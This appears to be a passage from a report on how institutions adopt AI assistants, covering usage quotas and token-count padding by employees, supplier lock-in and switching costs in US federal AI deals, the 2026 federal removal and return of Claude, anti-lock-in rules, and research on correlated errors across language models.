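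Low use does not always mean that employees dislike the assistant. In the Melbourne survey, 58% of the employees who never used AI at work said it was not helpful, required or used for their job, and 19% preferred to work without it. A better assistant might not change either group's habits. Some reluctant users also come to like the assistant they are given. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* estimated that encountering Copilot at work raised personal use of it by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for ChatGPT, which many people already used at home.

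### Accenture and Microsoft

Once using an assistant affects employees' careers, they have a reason to use it that has nothing to do with its quality. Accenture and Microsoft both created this incentive, but they counted different things.

In February 2026 Accenture, a consulting firm with almost 800,000 workers, began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that an internal email told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. Use of the firm's "key tools" would be visible in that summer's promotion decisions. The tools included AI Refinery and SynOps, both Accenture's own. The log-ins therefore measured use of a set of company tools, rather than of one assistant or of AI in general, and a manager's work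 with an outside assistant would not have counted, however good it was.

A log-in is also very weak evidence that a tool helped. Two people familiar with the policy criticized the tools, describing some as "broken slop generators", and one said they would "quit immediately" if the rule applied to them. Anyone who shared that view but wanted a promotion had good reason to log in every week. Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries and in its division for US federal contracts. It could compare their log-ins with everyone else's to estimate roughly how much use was voluntary, though the groups will differ in other ways.

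Microsoft's rule came earlier and was broader. In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who ran its developer division, told managers in an email that using AI was "no longer optional". They were to include it in their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance, and HR Grapevine (2025) reported that the company was considering a formal metric for the following financial year. One reported motive was slow internal adoption of Microsoft's own AI services, including Copilot. However, Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, reported that managers were also to count competitors' tools available inside the company. Engineers with access to Claude Code could therefore presumably satisfy the rule by using it, until Microsoft withdrew most of their licenses in 2026.

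From January 2026, Microsoft also had an internal leaderboard of the people who used the most tokens. In *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, Gergely interviewed a Microsoft engineer who deliberately inflated their token count. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes of features they never intended to work on. They were new to the company, worried about their job, and only wanted to avoid standing out for using too little AI.

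Microsoft then reversed course. By June its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was telling staff to stop wasting tokens (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*), and in August the company introduced limits (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). Some employees had been spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*. Employees may well have used more tokens in the spring for fear of looking idle, then fewer in the autumn for fear of looking wasteful, in which case neither change would be much evidence of whether the tools had improved.

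### When the count becomes the target

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target. This can happen without a formal link to pay or promotion. Amazon told employees that their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway. Some ran trivial tasks through the company's AI tool to climb a leaderboard, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

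Letting staff see average usage can be enough to push it up. Gergely reported that engineers at Salesforce could look up how much any colleague had spent on tokens, and that many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even if nobody finds a new use for the tool. An engineer at Meta, where staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, suspected that the company wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model. If so, the model could end up being trained on work that nobody wanted done, requested only to raise usage figures.

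Padding can be visible in the figures if someone looks beyond the total. At the Chinese medical-device company with a quota of 200 queries a month, Gong and colleagues found that 12% of the employees who used the assistant submitted exactly 200, and 95% submitted no more than 220. If employees had used it only as their work required, their query counts would have varied much more.

A quota also hides a fall in quality. Suppose 1,000 employees may use an assistant or ignore it. The 400 who like it send 150 queries a month each and the other 600 send 20 each, for a total of 72,000. The employer then requires everyone to send at least 100 a month. The 600 increase their use to 100 each, and the total rises to 120,000, although nobody likes the assistant more.

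Suppose an update makes the assistant worse, and 200 of the 400 who liked it start to behave like the reluctant group. If use were voluntary, the total would fall 36%, from 72,000 to 46,000, and somebody would probably investigate. Under the quota, it falls about 8%, from 120,000 to 110,000, which could be mistaken for the effect of a holiday week. With a quota of 200, everyone still sends 200 after the update, so the total does not change.

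Employers have a case for some pressure. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, argued that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Gong and colleagues likewise allow that limited gaming may be acceptable if it gets people to try a new tool. But an employer that applies pressure needs some way other than usage figures to tell whether the tool is any good. The researchers could read the queries, so they could separate work-related requests from repeated or irrelevant ones. Any employer with the same records could do this, although staff may become more guarded if they know that someone reads their queries.

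Shopify relied more on talking to employees. It renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were building. Those conversations could reveal waste among the heaviest users, but an employer also needs to talk to the people who stop at exactly 200.

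## How an institution becomes tied to its supplier

Users who cannot leave an assistant depend on the buyer's ability to switch suppliers, but often the buyer can't switch either, or can't do so cheaply. A buyer is *locked in* when changing supplier would cost it more than the better product is worth. The *switching cost* is everything the buyer must spend or give up to move, and it starts to build up before anyone signs a contract.

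### Bundles and introductory prices

Many institutions get their first assistant with software they already pay for, as Canada's federal departments did with Copilot. Canceling that assistant may save nothing, because its price is part of the office license. To stop paying for it, the buyer might have to replace its email and document software too. Suppose canceling saves nothing, and a rival costs $15 per person a month and gives answers worth $10 a month more than the bundled assistant's. Staff would prefer the rival, but switching would leave the buyer $5 per person worse off each month.

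The US government's deal with Google links several products. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, sets common terms for the whole government through a program called OneGov. Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the Gemini offer builds on an earlier 71% discount on Workspace, Google's office software, and includes 20% off Google's own cloud services. To switch suppliers, an agency that accepts all of it would have much more to replace than one that bought only a chatbot.

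OneGov's first AI prices were close to zero. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the government's previous price was $191 per user per year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users. Google charged $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini. Anthropic's price for Claude was $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

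There is a good case for such prices. In GSA's announcement of OpenAI's 2026 renewal, Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's contracting arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A buyer learns far more from a trial year than from a sales demonstration, and because three suppliers offered one at the same time, an agency could compare them.

At the start of a trial, an agency can choose between ChatGPT and Claude on price and quality. A year later, if its staff have worked only in ChatGPT, switching to Claude would also mean paying to move everyone. OpenAI could then charge more than Anthropic for an equally good assistant and still keep the agency as a customer, which is one reason a supplier might accept $1 for something it used to sell for $191,000.

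### Approval, stored work and habit

Government reviews of AI systems protect confidential data, but they also favor the supplier that passed first, because an office can't switch to a better assistant immediately. Under US federal rules, any AI system that an agency operates as an information system first needs an *authorization to operate*, in which an official reviews its security and accepts the remaining risk. An assistant that already has this authorization can stay in use while a competitor waits for review. Sweden's government similarly assessed Copilot's risks before authorizing it, and would presumably want to do the same for a replacement.

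People leave a lot of their work inside the assistant, including old conversations and saved instructions. Some also set up *custom agents*, versions of the assistant with their own instructions and documents for a particular job. A grants office might have an agent that checks applications against the rules and drafts replies. The office can copy the agent's instructions into another product in a minute, but IT staff would have to reconnect the agent to the grants database and reset its permissions, and someone would have to check that the new model applies the rules correctly. That check could take longer if the employee who wrote the instructions has left.

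An institution is less tied to its supplier if it runs its own chatbot and rents only the underlying model, as the State Department does. When the department replaced Claude, its staff's saved material could stay where it was, but staff still had to get used to a different model.

Users' habits are harder to transfer to a new assistant. People learn how much background an assistant needs, which of its answers to check and which requests to avoid. After a year, they may have stopped asking for things it does badly, so it fails less often even if it hasn't improved. A new assistant will fail in unfamiliar ways during the weeks when managers are deciding whether the change was a good idea. The familiar assistant really is more useful to these people at first, so a buyer relying on a short trial could reject a rival that would have served them better within a few months.

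### What the 2026 renewals changed

As the first OneGov offers neared their end, agencies were dealing with what FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) called "dependency on promotional pricing". The three suppliers have replaced or extended their offers on different terms.

| Supplier | First offer | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, no minimum, until December 31, 2028 |
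| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40% off usage, no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to February 28, 2027 |

OpenAI also waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), so agencies pay only for what their staff use, at half the normal rate. If 1,000 employees each use tokens normally priced at $20 a month, the agency pays $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. That is less than the $191,000 it would have paid before OneGov, but $119,999 more than under the first offer.

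Charging by use restores some of the pressure on the supplier that a fixed fee removes. If the contract also sets no minimum spend, an agency can move its work elsewhere without breaking the contract.

Billing by token also makes budgets less predictable. FedScoop cited a warning from the research firm Gartner that suppliers do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. An agency that has already overspent might limit everyone's use, and the supplier could mistake the drop in use for dissatisfaction. Gemini is still almost free until the end of February, so an agency short of money has a reason to steer staff toward it whatever they think of its answers.

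### When switching is worth the cost

A simple condition captures the buyer's decision. The buyer gains by moving only if

users × monthly gain per user × months > switching cost.

The monthly gain is the better assistant's value to the buyer, minus any difference in price. The number of months is how long the buyer expects to benefit, for example until its next contract decision.

Take a university system with 20,000 users. A rival assistant would be worth $3 more per user per month, and the university expects to keep it for 24 months. The total gain is 20,000 × $3 × 24 = $1.44 million. Switching costs $1.8 million, made up of these invented but plausible amounts:

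| What the university must pay for | Cost |
|---|---|
| An hour and a half of each user's time to learn the new assistant, at $40 an hour | $1,200,000 |
| Rebuilding and testing 300 custom agents, at $1,000 each | $300,000 |
| Security review, legal work and a new contract | $200,000 |
| Moving stored conversations and records | $100,000 |

The university stays, because moving would leave it $360,000 worse off. For moving to make sense, the rival would have to be worth at least $3.75 more per user per month ($1.8 million ÷ (20,000 users × 24 months)). The present supplier can therefore keep the contract while offering an assistant worth up to $3.75 less per user per month, or match the rival's quality and charge up to $3.75 more.

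The real margin may be wider, because the condition assumes that the university knows how much better the rival is, and its negotiators depend on users to tell them. If the university notices only half of the gain, the rival has to be $7.50 a month better before the university switches. One user's complaint involves very little money, but many complaints together could change the decision.

Smaller institutions can be more tightly locked in. With 2,000 users, a tenth as many, the cost of learning falls to $120,000, but the cost of a security review doesn't fall in proportion. If the other costs stayed at $600,000, the rival would have to be worth $15 more per user per month. If those other costs halved, it would still have to be worth $8.75 more.

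A fixed contract makes leaving early more expensive. Suppose the university pays $20 per user per month and has 12 months left. It owes the remaining $4.8 million even if it leaves now, so it would pay for two assistants during that year. This raises the switching cost to $6.6 million, and the rival would have to be $13.75 per user per month better to justify the move. Most buyers with such contracts will therefore consider leaving only at renewal.

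Long contracts are especially risky when prices fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose $5 of the university's $20 monthly fee per user pays for running the model, and the rest covers support, security and profit. If the cost of running the model follows Epoch AI's trend, providing answers of the same quality will cost about 38 cents after a year. A university with a fixed price will still pay $5 per user, or about $92,000 a month more than the computing costs for 20,000 users.

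Suppliers often add newer models to existing subscriptions, which offsets some of that loss because the university gets better answers for the same fee. The university loses most under a contract that fixes both the price and the model. OpenAI's 27-month federal agreement has much less of this problem because the discount is a percentage of usage costs and agencies don't have to spend anything. If OpenAI lowers its normal prices, agencies should pay less too.

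### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government dropped a supplier without first weighing the consequences. On February 27, after Anthropic refused to remove its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. His post gave agencies six months to phase them out.

Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got no notice. On a Monday, probably March 2, the department emailed them that "as of today" they could no longer log in to Claude through its systems. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* reported that the email told them to move their work to another approved assistant. ChatGPT and Gemini were still available.

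HHS was about as well prepared for a sudden exit as an institution can be. It already had two alternatives running, so staff could switch without a new security review or contract. Most employees had also had little time to become attached to Claude, which the department introduced to everyone only in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*.

Some staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, had more to lose. One employee told NOTUS that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful of their assistants and that there was "no substitute" for it in serious scientific work such as reviewing studies and writing statistical code. The agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts, and the employee thought the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

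That is one anonymous person's estimate, made before the full effect was clear, and some of what the reviewers had learned about prompts would surely help them with Gemini. Just after the email arrived, the same employee could still use Claude through Elsa, the FDA's own chatbot. A notice on an internal website said that Gemini would become Elsa's main model and encouraged staff to start exploring it. People who used Claude through Elsa therefore had at least some time to compare it with Gemini, while those who logged in through the department's systems lost access that day.

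The price of the contract would have been a very poor guide to how disruptive switching would be. HHS adopted Claude after Anthropic's $1 offer, but the FDA employee was worried about a year of training. One State Department bureau had ordered only $18,960 worth of Anthropic's services that February, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026), but the department's switch affected everyone who used its internal chatbot.

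GSA made it harder to return to Anthropic by removing the company from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products with pre-negotiated terms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA also removed Anthropic from USAi, the government's shared AI platform.

### The court cases and Claude's return

Separately from the president's order, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies whose products might endanger national security. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, the Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The lawsuits produced conflicting results.

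Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in Northern California, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it the notice that due process requires, and that the Pentagon's designation was arbitrary. She ruled for the government on a few claims, including those against agencies that had not acted on the ban (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026).

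In the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. The decision rested on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic, but the wider ban remained blocked because Lin's ruling stayed in effect.

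Neither case gave federal employees any right to the assistant they preferred. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". An agency could have dropped Claude for an ordinary reason, such as price, and an FDA reviewer who depended on it would have had no legal complaint.

Claude returned to some civilian agencies. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that by September, staff at the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, had it alongside ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok. HHS had it again by October, when it announced plans to give Anthropic a limited contract without open competition to ensure "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". It is unclear when HHS employees regained access, or whether everyone who lost Claude in March has it back.

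HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing. Seven months earlier, it had told staff to do that work with other assistants. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the announcement looked like an admission of dependence. If switching had become too difficult or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. Agencies have to justify avoiding a competition, so HHS had a reason to exaggerate how unusual Claude was. But FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported that the department plans to hold a competition later and choose several suppliers.

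The episode shows that a locked-in buyer can still leave if someone with enough authority insists and others bear the cost. The FDA employee's opinion of Claude's scientific work did not influence the decision.

### Rules that make leaving easier

The US government already had rules on lock-in when it made the first OneGov AI deals. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued a memo known as M-25-22. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to put protections against lock-in into their AI contracts. These can include:

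- help from the old supplier in passing on what it knows
- data and models in a form that the agency can move
- rights to any code or models produced under the contract
- clear licensing terms and prices

The memo also suggests favoring suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements, discounts for buying everything from one company, and *tying* (making a customer take one product to get another). OpenAI's and Anthropic's new federal terms have no minimums. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on how to transfer its data, in what format, and when its access will end.

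Some of the memo's other provisions could help an agency find out whether a rival system is better. Contracts must let agencies test a system regularly. When agencies run independent tests, they must use their own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. Agencies should also consider, "where practicable", contract terms for collecting feedback from end users and using it to improve the system. This instruction is fairly weak, but it gives users some say in how the system is improved.

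The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from September 30, 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. GSA still cited it when announcing OpenAI's renewal in September 2026. It does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. The memo would therefore cover a separate chatbot but may not cover AI features in ordinary office software, where bundling is strongest. HHS introduced Claude across the department after the memo's rules had taken effect, yet later told other suppliers that none of them could replace Claude.

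The European Union's Data Act goes further by giving customers legal rights against suppliers. Its rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 12, 2025, and probably cover most assistants that companies sell as online services. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. The old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may currently charge no more than a switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

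These rights have limits. A penalty for ending a fixed contract early does not count as a switching charge, so a university with a year left could still face a large bill. Suppliers of basic computing infrastructure must help customers get equivalent results from their new service, but suppliers of finished software mainly have to provide open interfaces and data in a common format. A university could take its conversations, and probably the instructions its staff wrote for their agents, but it couldn't make another company's model follow those instructions in the same way. The law exempts services built largely for one customer from some of these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules further for some older contracts.

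In the university example, good data transfer might save the whole $100,000 for moving records and half of the $300,000 for rebuilding agents. The switching cost would fall from $1.8 million to $1.55 million, which is still more than the $1.44 million gain from switching. The supplier's product could be worth up to $3.23 less per user per month than a competitor's before switching made financial sense, compared with $3.75 without the data transfer. Most of the remaining cost is the time people need to learn a new assistant, which a right to export data does little to reduce. The right also belongs to the customer that signed the contract, so an employee who wants to leave the supplier must persuade the employer to use it.

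## Why users of one assistant make the same mistakes

Colleagues who all use one assistant tend to make the same mistakes. If the assistant misreads a clause in the travel policy, everyone who asks about that clause may get the same wrong answer. Errors that tend to occur together in this way are called *correlated errors*. A *monoculture* exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

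### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose 100 officials put the same question to an assistant, and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, five of them will be wrong, however closely their errors are related. Correlation changes how far the number strays from five. If N users each err with probability p, and the correlation between any two users' errors is r, the variance of the number who err is

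N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r].

The correlation between users' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the users always err together.

| Correlation (r) | Average number wrong out of 100 | Standard deviation | Chance that a colleague is also wrong when the first user is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 12.1 | 33.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 | 100% |

If 100 officials each have a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, ten or more will be wrong at once only about 3% of the time. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all 100 will be wrong at once 5% of the time. A benefits office could correct five bad letters in an afternoon, but it might need weeks to correct 100.

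The last column shows why a second opinion can fail. The chance that two users both err is p² + r × p(1 − p), a special case of a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply to pairs of AI models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Dividing by p gives the chance that a colleague errs when the first user has erred. At r = 0.3, this is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 33.5%. If an official gets a wrong answer and asks a colleague to check it with the same tool, the chance that the colleague will also be wrong is about one in three, though the official may assume it is one in 20.

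Shared mistakes also make committee votes less reliable. If three people vote and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If they all rely on one assistant and always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as one person deciding alone.

Correlation doesn't make errors more frequent, so if nobody compares or combines answers, and each mistake does the same harm however many other people make it, the institution should choose the most accurate assistant. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the task and on how similarly people phrase their questions.

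### Hiring and the origins of the worry

Much of the theory of monoculture is about hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

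Suppose the algorithm mistakenly ranks a mediocre candidate second. If both firms use it, whichever hires last will get that person. A recruiter who made different mistakes might have found that firm someone better. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used recruiters. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is limited. If it is accurate enough, both firms can use it without this loss. The loss can also be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warned that firms might not notice such an effect.

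Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned about applicants whom every firm rejects. They measured how often several systems all failed the same person, then divided that by how often it would happen if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, both would wrongly reject the same person 1% of the time if their errors were independent. If this actually happens 4% of the time, the ratio is 4.

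In experiments with credit and US census data, systems that learned from the same examples generally failed more of the same people than systems that learned from different examples. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one shared model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch, and the overlap depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model. An institution that trains a model further on its own records, as the Chinese medical-device company did, might therefore share fewer errors with other institutions, but its own employees would still all be using the same version.

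Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that several independent algorithms contain more information than one equally good algorithm. But in their simulations, a single shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did better still. They doubt that firms could always build one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

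The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to much of what officials do with an assistant. When a benefits office refuses an eligible applicant, nobody else gains a place. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well leading models applied eligibility rules, and in the first round of tests, in March 2026, every mistake was a refusal of someone who qualified. If all of an office's caseworkers relied on such a model, their errors would not cancel out, and the same kinds of applicant would be refused each time.

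### Models from different suppliers share errors too

Many models fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. A mandate therefore doesn't deprive an institution of as much useful disagreement as it would if each supplier's model failed on different questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 13%. One Google model and one from the company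 Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company agreed on more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. On Hugging Face, having the same developer was associated with nearly 7 points more agreement. Since institutions mostly choose among the most accurate models, they may find less variety than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

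Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to score real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job. If every firm uses the same model, the other three-quarters get no interviews at all. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% would have got none. Using several models therefore helped a great deal. Whether the models came from one company or several mattered much less.

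Switching to a different supplier doesn't help with a problem that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. But if the models' errors were independent, there would almost never be even one problem that all 67 failed.

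In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, averaging three models is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ [1 + 2 × 0.77]), slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro gives.

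This figure probably exaggerates how similar the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Even two people who ignored the questions, one always answering 40% and the other always 60%, would have perfectly correlated errors.

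Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users' forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but no more than Spiro would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Metaculus users are also more accurate than the models and free to ignore them, unlike an inexperienced official with one approved assistant.

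Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that the models overestimate now. Spiro compared only five topics, but the result suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people. If so, a mandate might often reinforce mistakes that staff would have made anyway.

### Shared weaknesses or hard questions

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether studies like these measure monoculture at all, since models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose a tenth of all questions are hard, and two unrelated models each get 41% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. On any particular question, their errors are independent. Across all the questions, though, both are wrong 1.69% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.3 between their errors.

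Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from HELM and Hugging Face with a method that estimates how hard each question is. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some remained, and the models grouped more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

However, the method treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, it will classify the affected questions as hard and find no monoculture. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem correlated. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which got some of the same questions right. The HELM result could therefore mean either that its models are fairly independent or that they are too similar for the method to work. Adjusting for difficulty also doesn't always remove the correlation. *Response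 drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the adjustment only reduced the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 among the models whose answers strayed furthest from what its 62 tasks required.

A second opinion is less useful when both models tend to make the same mistakes, whatever the cause. In the example with hard and easy questions, the second model is wrong 34% of the time when the first one is, even though the two models have nothing in common. But the cause affects what the user should do next. If the question is hard for every model, another company's assistant is unlikely to help much, and the user needs a specialist or the original document.

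Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest that changing supplier can reduce shared mistakes less than a buyer might hope. They used two kinds of *probe*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to get judgments from 15 models on whether claims were true. With one kind, errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With the other kind, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Much of this overlap depends on how often each model is wrong, so a buyer who adds a second model for variety could lose the benefit if that model is less accurate.

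### When users of one model get different answers

Errors can still differ among users of the same assistant, because people phrase questions differently and attach different documents, and because the model generates text partly at random. *Response drift across frontier large language models* scored how consistently each model answered, from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.85 for Claude and Gemini.

Small differences between prompts can make copies of a model behave much less alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), four copies of a model each had to decide, without communicating, whether to act, with a one-in-three chance of doing so. When each copy's prompt contained a different random identifier, two of the three models tested behaved almost as if the copies were independent. When the prompts were the same or had a similar structure,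 the copies' choices could coincide so often that the group did worse than if none of them had acted. This was a test of random choice, so adding a random number to the prompt probably wouldn't correct a model that is wrong about tax law. But the result suggests that giving staff standard prompts may make their mistakes more alike, even if it makes the assistant easier to use.

The institution's settings can have the same effect. If an administrator gives the assistant last year's travel rates, every employee who asks will get the wrong amount, no matter how good the model is or how they phrase the question.

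Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a developer who has only one set of data and wants to train several models that rarely all fail the same person. If each model had its own data and an independent 5% chance of failing a particular person, three models would all fail that person once in 8,000 times (0.05³). When the models share data, training again can help if the errors come from chance in the training process, but every model may fail in the same way if the data contain nobody like that person.

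Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group 37% of the time, while a sample of 5,000 will miss it only 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the extra data is necessary. Their results are mathematical and concern training new models, but someone who asks a finished assistant the same question twice faces a similar limit. A second attempt may fix an arithmetic slip, but it probably won't supply a rule the model never learned.

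Answers can also vary between users because the assistant repeats each user's own mistakes. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival exercise and then got advice from an assistant. The more of a person's errors the advice repeated, the worse their final ranking was. Two colleagues with different misconceptions could therefore get different wrong answers from the same assistant, which would make their errors less correlated but the assistant less useful to both.

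People make many of the same mistakes without a shared tool, so using one can reduce the errors they have in common. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese hospital with 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one, novices who had used a diagnostic AI on earlier cases made fewer errors in common when they later worked without it. In the other, novices who used the AI during training had more errors in common than those who used it only when diagnosing. A school that requires an assistant may therefore need to consider when students use it as well as which one.

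Improvements also reach everyone at once. In *Confidently Wrong*, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, although Anthropic had not announced a new version. If an office had used the model for similar work, its error rate could have fallen from about 10% to under 2% without anyone doing anything. An unannounced change for the worse would spread just as widely. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove, because it directly affects the outcome. An institution with one assistant has only one system to test and correct, but somebody still has to look for the error.

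### Similar writing and similar ideas

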